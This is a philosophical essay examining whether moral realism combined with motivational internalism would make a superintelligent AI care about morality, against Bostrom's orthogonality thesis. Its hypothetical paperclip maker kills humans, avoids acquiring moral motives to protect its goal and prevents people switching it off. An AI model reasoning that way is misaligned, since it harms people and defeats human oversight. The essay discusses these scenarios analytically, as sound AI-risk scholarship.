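□∀x∀φ [(J(x, φ) ∧ C(x)) → M(x, φ)]

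According to conditional internalism, necessarily, if an agent judges that it morally ought to φ and meets condition C, then it has some motivation to φ. An agent that makes this judgment but has no motivation to φ is a counterexample only if it also meets C. The thesis implies nothing about the motives of agents that don't meet C.

The combined argument therefore needs a substantial extra premise, that any sufficiently intelligent agent meets condition C. Internalists chose their conditions to exclude certain people who make moral judgments without being motivated by them, and an intelligent machine might fail to meet those conditions too. Dung makes this point briefly before setting the weaker forms aside. How serious the problem is depends on the condition.

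Smith's condition is practical rationality. If this simply meant being motivated by one's moral judgments, the thesis would be true by definition and would tell us nothing about moral judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roskies raised this objection against Smith. Faraci and McPherson avoid it by using "rational" in a structural sense, in which a person is rational if their attitudes fit together. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is irrational in this sense, whether or not it is raining.

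Smith's theory of moral judgment explains why an unmoved judge would be irrational in a similar way. He thinks that to judge it right to keep a promise is roughly to believe that one would want oneself to keep it if one were fully rational. If a woman believes this about herself but has no desire to keep the promise, her desires conflict with her own view of what she would want if she were fully rational. If she is rational, she will tend to remove the conflict by coming to have some desire to keep the promise.

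A very intelligent agent need not remove a conflict of this kind. The paperclip maker has good reason to avoid contradictory beliefs about whether a shipment has arrived, because they would disrupt its plans. A mismatch between its moral beliefs and its desires does not disrupt them, and if it ended the mismatch by acquiring a desire to keep promises, it would make fewer paperclips. So skill at achieving goals, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence, does not by itself bring the coherence that Smith's condition requires. An argument that reason requires this coherence of every agent would have to come from a theory of rationality, not from internalism.

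The paperclip maker may not be incoherent. Faraci and McPherson think the case for a rational link between judgment and motivation is clearest for judgments about what one ought to do all things considered. Suppose the machine judges that it morally ought to keep the promise, but that all things considered it ought to make as many paperclips as it can. Its motives then fit its overall judgment. To show that it is incoherent, one would have to defend the controversial claim that it cannot consistently rank paperclips above morality.

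### Normal agents and perceptive agents

Dreier proposed in 1990 that the link holds for people who are psychologically normal, though not in the statistical sense of "normal". As Faraci and McPherson explain it, we can make sense of someone who is unmoved by their moral judgments only against a background in which such judgments do motivate. The depressed carer learned what duty is when her duties moved her, and we understand her present judgments as a continuation of her earlier ones.

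They contrast her with a man who grows up without any such concepts and then joins a society that has them. He learns to follow the conversation and to use "ought" as his neighbours do, but he never feels any motivation to do what he says he ought to do. We are more inclined to suspect that he is only using the word in inverted commas.

The paperclip maker is much more like the newcomer than the carer. It may have learned the word "ought" from millions of pages of human writing without having had the motives that usually go with it. An internalist who follows Dreier could describe it as making moral judgments in an abnormal way, or as not making any, but neither description implies that it has those motives.

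The machine also shows how unclear the condition is, a complaint Svavarsdóttir had already made about human cases. If "normal" means normal for a human being, the machine fails the condition. But if it means normal for an agent's own kind, and every machine of this design is indifferent to morality, then the machine is normal and would be a counterexample to the thesis unless internalists could show on other grounds that it makes no moral judgments.

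Some non-cognitivists explain the role of normality differently. They hold that a moral judgment is a disposition to act, which depression can mask without removing. Faraci and McPherson compare this with a vase packed in a box, which is still fragile though the packing keeps it from breaking. On this view, any agent that makes a moral judgment, including the paperclip maker, has some disposition to act on it. But if something else always masked that disposition, it would never affect how many paperclips the agent made.

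A third condition is moral perception, which Björklund and colleagues associate with the philosopher John McDowell and others. On this view, someone who fully perceives what is right in a situation will want to do it. A man unmoved by a stranger's distress has failed to see something about the stranger, even if he can correctly say that he ought to help.

This condition is the most promising one for the combined argument because it makes the lack of a motive an intellectual failing, which an agent that understood more might be less likely to have. But McDowell's followers do not think that every true moral belief brings this perception with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the perception as belonging to virtuous people, who see each situation in light of a wider understanding of how to live. The paperclip maker could hold every true moral belief without this outlook.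 Someone who relies on McDowell must show that high intelligence would supply both the beliefs and the outlook.

### Moving the link to the community

Other internalists don't require a person's moral judgments to motivate that person at the time. On this view, which Björklund and colleagues call deferred internalism, a moral judgment must either motivate the person who makes it or be suitably connected to other moral judgments that do motivate. These may be the person's own earlier judgments, as in the aid worker's case, or the judgments of other people in the person's community.

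The main evidence for the communal version comes from imaginary societies. Faraci and McPherson describe a planet called Anethicalia, whose inhabitants speak a language that sounds exactly like English. They often say that they "ought" to save the dying and look after their children, but none of them is ever moved by these remarks. Dreier imagined a community called the Sadists, who apply one of their words to the same acts that we call right, such as helping and telling the truth, but are repelled by whatever the word applies to. Many people who would credit Patrick with a moral judgment hesitate to credit whole populations like these with moral judgments.

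Externalists have doubted that such cases show much. Faraci and McPherson suggest on their behalf that moral judgments might simply be beliefs about matters like cooperation and the needs of one's friends. A people who cared about none of these things would have had no reason to develop a vocabulary for them, so the story is bizarre and our reactions to it may not be good evidence.

Even if the communal version is true, it doesn't help the combined argument, because it allows for the kind of agent the argument is supposed to rule out. Suppose a company builds the paperclip maker and trains it among human beings, most of whom have at least some motivation to do what they think is right. The machine's community then satisfies the requirement, so the machine can make genuine moral judgments without having any moral motive of its own.

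The communal version also fails to support the argument in the case of a whole civilisation of paperclip makers that has never had contact with anyone else. If moral judgments have never moved any of them, the communal version implies only that they do not make moral judgments, not that they would start to care about morality as they became more intelligent.

### The de dicto reading

Necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried. This doesn't stop any bachelor from marrying. If he does marry, he is no longer a bachelor, and that is all the necessity amounts to. Using B for "is a bachelor" and U for "is unmarried", we can distinguish two claims:

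□∀x [B(x) → U(x)]

∀x [B(x) → □U(x)]

The upper formula is true, and means that there could not be a married bachelor. The lower one is false, because it means that every man who is now a bachelor is incapable of being married. Philosophers call a necessity of the upper kind *de dicto*, because it attaches to a whole statement, and a necessity of the lower kind *de re*, because it attaches to the things themselves. (The same Latin terms earlier distinguished two desires to do what is right. Here they distinguish two claims about necessity.)

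Jon Tresan argued in 2006 that the necessity in internalism may be only *de dicto*. Tresan (2008), in *Metaethical Internalism*, explains the proposal by comparing moral beliefs with inspiring beliefs. Joe's belief that God loves him inspires him to get out of bed each morning. Necessarily, an inspiring belief inspires someone. But nothing in the nature of Joe's belief forces it to inspire him. He could have had the same belief without being inspired by it, and then it would not have been an inspiring belief.

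Moral beliefs may work in the same way. Suppose wrongness is some property of actions, and two agents believe that killing has this property. One of them wants to avoid killing and the other doesn't care. On Tresan's proposal, their beliefs may have the same content, but only the belief that comes with a motive counts as a moral belief. What a moral belief is about could therefore be "apprehended with a shrug", in Tresan's phrase, by an agent who has no moral belief.

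The non-cognitivist Simon Blackburn pointed out to Tresan that this makes moral beliefs moral only by accident. It seems strange that someone's belief that killing is wrong could have been the same belief without being a moral one. Tresan replies that we easily confuse things with the concepts we use to think about them. A car also seems to be necessarily a car, but the same lump of metal could have come together by chance in a world without minds, where it would not have been a car because nobody could have made it or used it for driving.

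The reply shows that the proposal is coherent, but not that "moral belief" is a concept of this kind. Tresan also argues that the usual evidence for internalism, which is largely our reluctance to say that unmoved people have moral beliefs, supports nothing stronger. If we are reluctant because the concept requires a motive, the reluctance is evidence about when the concept applies, but not about whether a belief can make anyone want anything. A later paper, *Internalismo Motivacional*, uses the same distinction to criticise arguments from internalism to the rejection of moral realism.

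In symbols, the *de dicto* thesis is the same as the unconditional one, so the combined argument remains valid but becomes useless. We can't use the truth that all bachelors are unmarried to show that a man is single, because we have to find out whether he is married before we can call him a bachelor. Similarly, to establish that the paperclip maker has made a moral judgment, we would first have to establish that it has a moral motive, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

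The table sets out the results for a paperclip agent that is highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

| Form of internalism | When moral judgment brings motivation | Does the combined argument go through for the paperclip agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Always | Yes, if the agent makes a genuine moral judgment, but the motive may be tiny |
| Conditional on practical rationality | When the judge's attitudes fit together | Only if high intelligence guarantees this coherence |
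| Conditional on normality | When the judge is psychologically normal | No, because an intelligent agent may be abnormal in the relevant way |
| Conditional on moral perception | When the judge fully perceives what is right | Only if high intelligence guarantees this perception |
| Communal | In the community generally, with exceptions | No, because the agent can judge and be unmoved |
| *De dicto* | Always, because a belief without a motive does not count as a moral judgment | Valid, but we must show that the agent has a motive before we can say that it judges |

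### Dung's reply

Dung (2024) grants his opponents the unconditional form of internalism and argues that the combined argument still fails. He thinks the argument treats internalism as a prediction about the effects of moral judgments, as if a machine would first judge that killing is wrong and that judgment would then produce a desire not to kill. In his view, internalism is a conceptual claim about what has to be true of someone before we are justified in saying that she makes a moral judgment.

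He supports this reading with what internalists say about amoralists. They do not usually deny that there could be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on ethics, gives good moral advice, and has no motivation to behave morally. They say only that she is not genuinely judging that she ought to do anything. She may be using "ought" in inverted commas, for instance, or may lack some of the concepts she appears to use.

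Dung then asks us to imagine a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and, without hesitation, turns all humans into paperclips. Internalism doesn't rule this out. It implies only that the machine wasn't making a genuine moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting."

Denying that the machine makes moral judgments offers no comfort, and a suggestion by Faraci and McPherson helps explain why. They propose that we treat someone as a moral judge partly because we think we can reason with her about what to do and have some chance of influencing her. If so, when we deny that the machine makes moral judgments, we may largely be saying that moral arguments will not move it, which we would already have discovered when it ignored them.

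Someone who makes the combined argument can reply that the knowledge premise, not internalism, was supposed to show that the machine makes genuine judgments. But Dung holds that on every internalist account, amoralists fail to make moral judgments because their supposed judgments don't play the right role in motivating them. This failure has nothing to do with their intelligence, so making them more intelligent would not change it.

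This is clearly right if moral judgments are desire-like attitudes, or if Tresan is right about the concept of a moral belief. It is less clear on Bromwich's view, which Dung includes in his list, that amoralists do not understand the moral terms they use, because greater intelligence sometimes corrects a failure of understanding. If the understanding that amoralists lack is simply being motivated, Dung is still right. But if it is an insight that brings motivation with it, as McDowell thinks, a more intelligent agent might be more likely to have it, and Dung has not shown otherwise.

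### What it takes to grasp a moral truth

The argument between Dung and his opponents depends on what a phrase like "grasps the moral truth" means. The phrase can describe a skill. The paperclip maker would have this skill if it could sort the wrong acts from the permissible ones in a thousand difficult cases without a mistake, identify the features that make the acts wrong, and predict what people will do when they hear about them. Dung allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering the question of what it ought to do. Intelligence may well be enough for this skill, if there are moral truths and an agent can discover them by reasoning. But the skill doesn't guarantee a motive, because a machine could get every case right without being moved to act on its answers.

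The phrase can also mean making a full moral judgment, the kind that internalists say necessarily motivates. If internalism is true and the machine grasps a moral truth in this sense, it has some motivation to act accordingly. But intelligence may not be enough for a full moral judgment, and a perfect score on the thousand cases would not show that the machine had made one.

If grasping a moral truth means classifying and predicting correctly, the knowledge premise is plausible, but internalism does not apply. Internalism does apply if grasping means full moral judgment, but then the knowledge premise needs much more support than the observation that clever agents find things out. The combined argument looks stronger than it is when someone uses "grasp" in the weaker sense to defend the knowledge premise and in the stronger sense to derive a motive.

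Jokes provide a parallel. A man with no sense of humour might learn to predict exactly which jokes an audience will laugh at, and to explain why they work. Some people would say he gets the jokes, and others would say that getting a joke requires being amused by it. We can use "get" either way. But on the second usage, his skill at predicting laughter does not show that he gets any jokes, or that he would begin to if he became better at predicting.

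If Tresan is right, the dilemma also covers a machine that does more than sort acts but does not yet make a full moral judgment. Such a machine might sincerely believe, for good reasons, that killing is wrong, and a realist would be inclined to call this knowledge. On his view, though, even a belief with the same content as ours could leave the machine unmoved, and it would then not be the kind of judgment that internalism is about. So the objection does not depend on supposing that machines can only imitate moral thought.

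### Does an unmoved agent miss any truths?

The best answer to the dilemma starts from moral realism. If there are moral truths, an agent that cannot make genuine moral judgments cannot know them, because knowing a truth requires judging it to be true. Such an agent is ignorant of a class of truths, perhaps the most important class. It should not count as fully intelligent, just as someone who couldn't grasp any truths of arithmetic would hardly count as fully intelligent. So a fully intelligent agent would make genuine moral judgments and have the motives that go with them.

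Whether an unmoved agent misses any truths depends on why it fails to make moral judgments. On Tresan's account, it need not miss any. The machine's belief about killing can have the same content as a moral belief, so it is true if the moral belief is true. The machine lacks only the motive that would make the belief a moral one. Similarly, a man unmoved by the thought of God's love believes no less about God than Joe does.

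The answer is no stronger if moral judgments are attitudes like approval or planning. An agent that disapproves of nothing lacks an attitude, which is not obviously a kind of ignorance. Many people who accept this account also doubt that there are moral truths of the sort realists believe in. If they are right, there are no such truths for the machine to miss.

If something like McDowell's view is correct, the answer is much stronger, because the unmoved machine has failed to see something real about the people it kills, however many correct moral verdicts it can list. The defender of the combined argument should therefore adopt a theory on which some moral insight both represents the world and necessarily moves whoever has it. Such a theory claims much more than internalism, which is compatible with all these theories.

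An agent can still miss a truth without being less intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Suppose the paperclip maker lacks McDowell's insight, but predicts human behaviour as accurately as anyone could and always gets what it wants. Declining to call it fully intelligent would not make it any worse at building factories or preventing people from switching it off. If we define intelligence to include moral insight, the conclusion of the combined argument no longer applies to the paperclip maker, and so no longer conflicts with the orthogonality thesis.

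The comparison with arithmetic fails for this reason. An agent that could not add would miscount its supplies and run out, so it would have a reason to learn whatever its goal was. The paperclip maker has no such reason to acquire genuine moral judgments. In a short summary of his article, Dung compares an agent revising its final goals with a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason not to let that goal change, because he might end up playing for the other side. If internalism is true, acquiring genuine moral judgments means acquiring motives that compete with making paperclips. A paperclip maker that understood this would have a reason to avoid such judgments, even if it could redesign itself to make them.

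The defender's position would be stronger if agents without moral insight also made mistakes about other things. They might, if moral learning and other learning depend on each other, as Dung says Railton proposes. But Railton does not claim that a brilliant agent with no moral sensitivity is impossible. His proposal is also a hypothesis about how minds learn, and its truth does not depend on whether moral judgments necessarily motivate.

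## Can moral realism and internalism both be true?

Anyone who makes the combined argument must hold that moral judgments represent facts, since otherwise an intelligent agent could not discover that they are true. They must also hold that these judgments move whoever makes them. Many philosophers doubt that any state of mind could do both. They usually explain the doubt with three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent:

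1. Cognitivism: moral judgments are beliefs.
2. Internalism: necessarily, whoever judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated, at least to some degree, to do it.
3. The Humean theory of motivation: a belief never motivates anyone without a separate desire.

Smith called the difficulty of reconciling these claims "the moral problem" and named his book after it.

Suppose Maya judges that she ought to repay money she borrowed from her brother. If cognitivism is true, her judgment is a belief. If the Humean theory is true, this belief can move her only together with a desire, such as a desire to be fair to her brother or to do what is right. Since any such desire is separate from the belief, Maya could judge that she ought to repay the money and have no motivation to do so. Internalism implies that this is impossible, so at least one of cognitivism, the Humean theory and internalism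 must be false.

The conflict depends on the word "separate". If having a moral belief guaranteed a matching desire, Maya could not have the belief without the desire. The conflict would also disappear if every possible agent had to have a desire to do what is right, but assuming this means assuming that the paperclip maker already cares about morality. Tresan's *de dicto* internalism is also consistent with the other two claims, but it cannot help show that a machine will have moral motives.

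Realists have to accept cognitivism, because they think moral judgments state facts. So a realist who accepts internalism in the sense the combined argument requires has to reject the Humean theory. This is a lot to ask, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as probably still the dominant view, and many who hold it are realists.

### Why think that beliefs cannot motivate?

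Two people believe that it will rain. One brings in her washing because she wants it dry, and the other leaves his plants outside because he wants them watered. Neither would have acted on that belief without a desire, and Humeans think that all motivation requires one. Their theory does not specify which desires move people to act morally. A man might keep his promises because he cares about his friends, because he wants his neighbours to think well of him, or because he wants to do what is right.

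Humeans sometimes argue that a moral belief is not enough to motivate, because people with the same moral belief can have different motives. Two people may agree that they have a duty to give to famine relief, yet one sends Oxfam a cheque while the other feels no inclination to. Russ Shafer-Landau answers that the two people may differ in their other beliefs, or that the second may have a stronger motive to keep the money. This answer is reasonable for many cases, but it is hard to apply to someone like Patrick, who shows no sign of a competing motive.

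A more ambitious argument is about what beliefs and desires are. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake that changing the list would not correct. But if the detective has written "butter", he should change it to "margarine". The two lists might contain the same words, but the shopper is supposed to make his purchases match his list, whereas the detective is supposed to make his list match the purchases.

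Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in the same way, and they call this a difference in "direction of fit". A belief is like the detective's list. If Maya believes her brother is at home and then sees him in the street, she should give up the belief. A desire is like the shopper's list. If she wants him to be at home and sees him in the street, she has made no mistake, and she may keep the desire and ask him to go home.

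According to the Humean theory, anyone who is motivated must have a desire in addition to her beliefs. The argument is that being motivated means having a goal, which means being in a state that disposes one to change the world until it fits the goal. Desires do this, but beliefs don't. Nor could a single state be both a belief and a desire that one's brother is at home, because seeing him in the street would tend to remove the belief but not the desire.

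### Non-cognitivism

Non-cognitivists avoid the conflict by denying that moral judgments are beliefs. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that morality moves people to act and that reason alone cannot do this, so moral distinctions do not come from reason. On one reading, he meant that moral judgments are feelings of approval and disapproval. (On another, they are beliefs about what an impartial observer would feel.)

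Later non-cognitivists describe the attitude differently. Hare thought that someone who sincerely judges that he ought to repay a debt accepts a command to repay it, addressed to himself among others. Simon Blackburn thinks moral judgments express attitudes such as approval and disapproval. For Allan Gibbard, to think that repaying the debt is the thing to do is to plan to repay it if one is ever in the debtor's situation. People who accept commands, disapprove of acts or make plans already have some motivation, so all three can explain internalism while keeping the Humean theory.

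Their main difficulty is with sentences that mention a moral view without endorsing it. Peter Geach, who raised the problem in the 1960s, used an example like "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong." A person who says this need not disapprove of lying. But if she also accepts that lying is wrong, she can infer that getting her little brother to lie is wrong. The inference is valid only if "lying is wrong" means the same in both places, which is hard to explain if its meaning consists in expressing disapproval. Gibbard and others have proposed solutions, but the problem is one of the main reasons many philosophers remain cognitivists.

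Blackburn argues that there can be moral truths even if non-cognitivism is true. He points out that "It is true that cruelty is wrong" adds little to "Cruelty is wrong", so anyone who disapproves of cruelty can say both. She can even say that cruelty would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. On his account, she is then expressing her disapproval of cruelty in that imagined case. He calls this project quasi-realism, because it aims to justify talking as realists do without accepting their picture of moral facts.

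A quasi-realist can therefore accept the words of premise 1, that there are moral truths, but she has to understand the knowledge premise differently. When she says that the paperclip maker would come to know that killing is wrong, she partly means that it would come to disapprove of killing. The comparison with mathematics does not support this prediction. A mathematician who accepts a faulty proof has made a mistake, and a cleverer one would be more likely to notice it. But the paperclip maker could know exactly how much its victims would suffer and how their families would grieve, and still not disapprove of killing them. On the non-cognitivist's account, it has missed no further fact. The quasi-realist will condemn its indifference, but in doing so she expresses her own attitude.

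Non-cognitivists accept that discoveries can change people's moral views. A woman who learns that pigs are terrified in a slaughterhouse may come to disapprove of it because she was already against causing terror. The paperclip maker could learn the same fact and use it only to predict how pigs behave. Facts about terror change someone's goals only if they already have attitudes that make those facts matter to them.

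A defender of the combined argument can't use non-cognitivism, the most familiar explanation of why moral judgments motivate. If moral judgments are attitudes, an agent that makes one is motivated, but we no longer have a reason to expect intelligence to lead it to make any.

### Externalist realism

Externalist realists keep cognitivism and the Humean theory and give up internalism. David Brink, Richard Boyd and Peter Railton developed this position in the 1980s. Boyd and Railton think moral facts are natural facts, of the same general kind as facts about health. Boyd thinks good things are roughly those that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, physical health and control over one's own life, and that tend to support each other. Railton thinks the morally right act is roughly the one it would be rational to choose if one gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected.

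If moral facts are like this, people can investigate them by observation and use them to help explain events. Railton suggests that when a society disregards the interests of a large group, the resulting discontent may lead to unrest. The paperclip maker would then have a use for moral knowledge, since it might want to know whether a strike was likely at one of its factories. The knowledge premise is therefore more plausible on this view than on most others.

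But an agent could also have this knowledge and not care. A doctor who knows what keeps people alive also knows how to kill them, and whether she treats or poisons her patients depends on what she wants. The paperclip maker might learn that closing a hospital would be wrong, on Railton's account of wrongness, and treat this as a fact about how many people would lose out. The externalist realist can therefore accept that a superintelligence would know the moral truths and still expect it to keep making paperclips.

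### Anti-Humean realism

Realists who want to keep internalism have to hold that moral beliefs can motivate without a separate desire. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Russ Shafer-Landau are among the realists who think beliefs can do this. Anti-Humeans, as people who hold this view are called, disagree about how it happens. Some think a moral belief moves a person directly, while others think it first produces a desire and the two then move her together.

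The direction-of-fit argument shows at most that a motivated person has a desire, which leaves open whether a belief produced it. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel distinguished desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from desires that we have because of something we believe. For example, a woman who is warm at noon might pack a coat because she believes she will be cold that night. She does want to be warm that night, but Nagel would say that she wants this because she recognises a reason to look after herself later, not because she has a further desire for her future comfort. Humeans think that she does have this further desire, and that someone who lacked it would leave the coat at home.

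Margaret Little has answered the claim that a single state could not be both a belief and a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she replies that a state could have both directions of fit if they concerned different propositions. For example, a woman who sees an old man struggling with his luggage might believe that he ought to have help and also want him to have it. If she learned that he was only rehearsing a play, she would give up the belief. But the fact that nobody has helped him yet is not evidence against it. So her belief that he ought to have help could, without contradiction, also be her desire that he get it. J. E. J. Altham called such states "besires".

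This reply shows that direction of fit does not rule out besires, but not that anyone has them. Smith objects that a person can seemingly have the belief without the desire. The woman who stopped looking after her uncle when she became depressed appears to have kept her belief about her duty and lost the desire. If so, the belief and the desire were separate states. A defender of besires has to say that she lost her original state and now has an ordinary belief with similar content, which is a less natural description of her.

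Shafer-Landau offers more direct evidence that beliefs motivate. If someone who has resisted a strong temptation is asked why he did the right thing, he will probably say that he believed it was right, without mentioning a desire. Shafer-Landau also describes a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer. She goes to law school and works half-heartedly, then spends a summer as a carpenter, discovers that she loves it and drops out of law school. He thinks she never wanted to be a lawyer, so her false belief about what she wanted must have moved her to enrol.

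Neither point is strong evidence. People are often wrong about why they act, and the man who resisted temptation may have had a desire that he didn't think to mention. The law student may have wanted to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like, or she may have enrolled to please her parents or for the pay. Little thinks that local arguments like these will not settle the dispute, because it depends on much larger theories of agency and responsibility.

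### McDowell on what a kind person sees

McDowell has such a theory. Imagine two guests at a party who notice a man by the window, close to tears. One is kind and sees at once that somebody should go over to him. The other sees only a man with wet eyes and goes on talking. On McDowell's view, we can fully explain why the kind guest crosses the room by describing how she saw the situation. We can also say that she wanted to comfort the man, but this adds nothing to the explanation, since anyone who saw the situation as she did would have wanted the same thing.

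McDowell adds that a virtuous person does not weigh what morality requires against the attractions of doing something else. The kind guest was enjoying her conversation, but once she notices the man, her enjoyment no longer seems a reason to stay. McDowell says that the requirement "silences" it. On this view, another guest who goes over reluctantly, wishing he could stay, does not see the situation quite as she does. The two guests therefore differ in what they understand, whereas a Humean would say that they understand the same thing and want different things.

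The skilled torturer is a difficult case for McDowell. The torturer may perceive his victim's fear more accurately than a kind person would, but he uses what he sees to hurt the victim more. McDowell can answer that the torturer does not see the fear as a reason to stop. Humeans will agree, and say this is because he doesn't want to stop. The example does not refute McDowell, but to resist the Humean explanation he has to show that seeing something as a reason is a way of being right about the world and doesn't partly consist in wanting something.

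McDowell tries to show this by arguing that nobody could write down rules that pick out all and only the kind acts. Telling a dying man the truth may be kind one day and cruel the next. McDowell thinks an outsider who did not share a kind person's concerns would not see what the kind acts have in common, and so could not reliably identify new ones. If he is right, an agent that cared only about paperclips would make mistakes about kindness that a kind person would not.

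But the paperclip maker could also study kind people. If it could predict what a kind person would say about each new case, it could identify kind acts as well as she can. It would have to understand kind people extremely well, but not share their concerns. McDowell would deny that it sees what the kind person sees, and he may be right, but it would make no more mistakes than she does, so its mistakes would no longer be evidence that it was missing something.

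Rejecting the Humean theory is not enough to establish internalism, since Shafer-Landau rejects it and is still an externalist. An anti-Humean theory supports the combined argument only if it implies that moral beliefs motivate every possible agent that has them, or at least every sufficiently intelligent one.

### Mackie's argument from queerness

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that moral facts that motivated everyone who knew them would be "queer", meaning utterly unlike anything else in the universe. Knowing that a liquid is poisonous can lead a mother to lock it away and a murderer to pour it into a glass. Knowing that something is heavy, hot or expensive doesn't move everyone in the same direction either. But if goodness were objective, Mackie thought, anyone acquainted with a good end would pursue it whatever they happened to desire, as if the end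 had "to-be-pursuedness" built into it.

Mackie also thought that we could not explain how anyone knew about such facts. We can learn what things are like through our senses and instruments, but it is unclear how we could use them to detect a demand that something be done. We would need a special faculty for perceiving moral facts, and we have no independent evidence of one. Sharon Street has since developed a related worry that evolution would have shaped our moral beliefs whether or not they matched any such facts.

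Mackie was a cognitivist. He thought that people who make moral judgments are trying to describe objective values that are binding on everyone. He also thought that no such values exist, so he concluded that these judgments are all false. This view is called the error theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with our view of medieval talk of unicorns, which was meant to describe real animals with magical horns, though there were none.

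Externalist realists answer Mackie by giving up internalism. They deny that moral facts have the motivating power he attributes to them. If wrongness is the sort of property that Railton describes, then knowing that an act is wrong motivates only people who care about others, just as knowing that a drink is poisonous motivates only people who care about the harm it would do.

Other realists point out that Mackie's picture of objective value, which he took from Plato, is too strong. Realists need not hold that moral facts would move everyone who grasped them, regardless of their psychology, let alone override all their other desires. This is a good defence of realism, but it gives little help to the combined argument. Even if moral motives can be weak, that argument still requires moral truths to motivate every sufficiently intelligent agent to some degree, including one that had only ever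 wanted paperclips. Weak motivation of this kind is as hard to explain as strong motivation.

She might say that moral beliefs, not moral facts, have the power to motivate, since internalism is a thesis about judgments. But she has to explain why believing that an act is wrong motivates everyone when believing that it is illegal or expensive does not. Mackie's puzzle remains unless she can point to something special about wrongness, or about what it takes to think of an act as wrong.

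Another reply is that there also seem to be facts about what people ought to believe. If a suspect's fingerprints are on the knife, two witnesses saw him, and he has confessed, then a detective ought to believe that he did it. This "ought" is not moral, but it is no easier to observe than a moral one. If Mackie's argument were good, it would seem to show that nobody ever ought to believe anything, including Mackie's conclusion.

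The reply casts doubt on the idea that facts about what we ought to do are too strange to exist. But it doesn't show that moral facts would motivate a paperclip-making machine. The machine will follow the evidence about where its iron is because it would otherwise make fewer paperclips. Being moved by the wrongness of killing wouldn't help it make paperclips in the same way.

Christine Korsgaard shares Mackie's doubts about objective values of Plato's kind, but she thinks he was wrong that nothing in the world could both tell us what to do and make us do it, because people and other animals do both all the time. A child who screams when someone treads on her foot gives him a reason to move and usually gets him to. The example makes Mackie's demand seem less mysterious, but the scream motivates people who can sympathise with the child, or who at least recognise that her pain matters. It doesn't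 explain how the scream could motivate a machine that heard it only as information about where her foot was.

In his own reply, McDowell compares values with colours. Something is red, roughly, if it looks red to normal perceivers in good light. We can't explain what redness is without mentioning how things look to such perceivers, but tomatoes really are red, and someone who calls them blue is wrong. Similarly, McDowell thinks an act can really be cruel even though we can't explain cruelty without mentioning the responses it merits from people with the right sensibility. He insists on "merits" because an act is still cruel when people fail to respond to it as they should.

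This is perhaps the best explanation of how a real feature of the world could be tied to motivation, but it creates a problem for the knowledge premise. A bat would not come to see red by becoming more intelligent, because it lacks the right kind of eyes. If seeing that cruelty is wrong requires a sensibility that humans acquire through upbringing and shared ways of life, a paperclip maker might never acquire it, however well it reasoned. A defender of the premise would have to show that any sufficiently intelligent agent would have this sensibility.

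The combined argument therefore needs a much more specific view than realism plus internalism. Its defender has to hold that some moral truths are independent of what anyone wants, and that believing them necessarily motivates any agent intelligent enough to discover them. She could try to establish this with an anti-Humean theory of moral insight, or with a rationalist theory like Smith's, on which moral beliefs motivate people insofar as they are rational.

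### How many philosophers hold both views?

Some philosophers accept both realism and internalism, though nobody knows exactly how many. Based on the 2020 PhilPapers figures that Dung reports, the share of metaethicists who accept both is between about 7 and 41 per cent. Internalists made up 41.18 per cent, and 34.65 per cent did not favour realism. Even if everyone who did not favour realism was an internalist, that leaves 6.53 per cent who were internalists and favoured realism. If every internalist was also a realist, the share would be the full 41.18 per cent.

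PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* reports a correlation of 0.194 between moral realism and externalism in the earlier survey of 2009, which covered 931 philosophers of all specialities. Realists were therefore somewhat more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, as one would expect if the conflict between the three claims had persuaded some of them. But the correlation is weak, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If it also held among the metaethicists surveyed in 2020, and we treat each question as yes-or-no, about 22 per cent of them would be both realists and internalists, compared with 27 per cent if the two opinions were unrelated.

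*How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?*, an informal analysis posted online, counted the answers of respondents who had made theirs public. Of those with definite views on realism, cognitivism and internalism, about 34 per cent accepted all three. This is higher than the estimate for metaethicists partly because the count leaves out everyone who was undecided. A reader commenting on the post objected that many philosophers had probably considered internalism only as a claim about humans. If so, fewer may accept the version that the combined argument requires, which also covers machines.

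The word "realism" is also a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* quotes Crispin Wright's remark that a philosopher who calls herself a realist has probably, for most audiences, done little more than "clear her throat". PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 include a more detailed question, answered by 1,024 philosophers of all specialities. About 32 per cent favoured naturalist realism, which includes Boyd's and Railton's views, and 27 per cent favoured non-naturalism, on which moral facts are not natural facts. Another 21 per cent chose constructivism, which many philosophers understand as the view that moral truths depend in some way on the standpoint of those who make moral judgments. Some constructivists may call themselves realists, but they do not believe in moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants.

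These numbers are not evidence that realism or internalism is true, or that the two are compatible. Professional opinion also changes. According to PhilPapers' results on moral motivation, support for internalism in a comparable group of departments fell from 35 to 30 per cent between 2009 and 2020, while support for externalism rose from 30 to 33 per cent.

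## Would high intelligence bring knowledge of moral truths?

Even if moral realism and internalism are both true, moral truths cannot motivate an agent that never discovers them, so the combined argument needs the knowledge premise. Whether that premise holds depends on what "intelligent" means and on how anyone discovers moral truths. Many people find it obvious because intelligent people are good at finding things out.

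### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for fearing superintelligent AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its premises are that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think the first premise is true of general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have and that a superintelligence would have more of. They think the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. If so, the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

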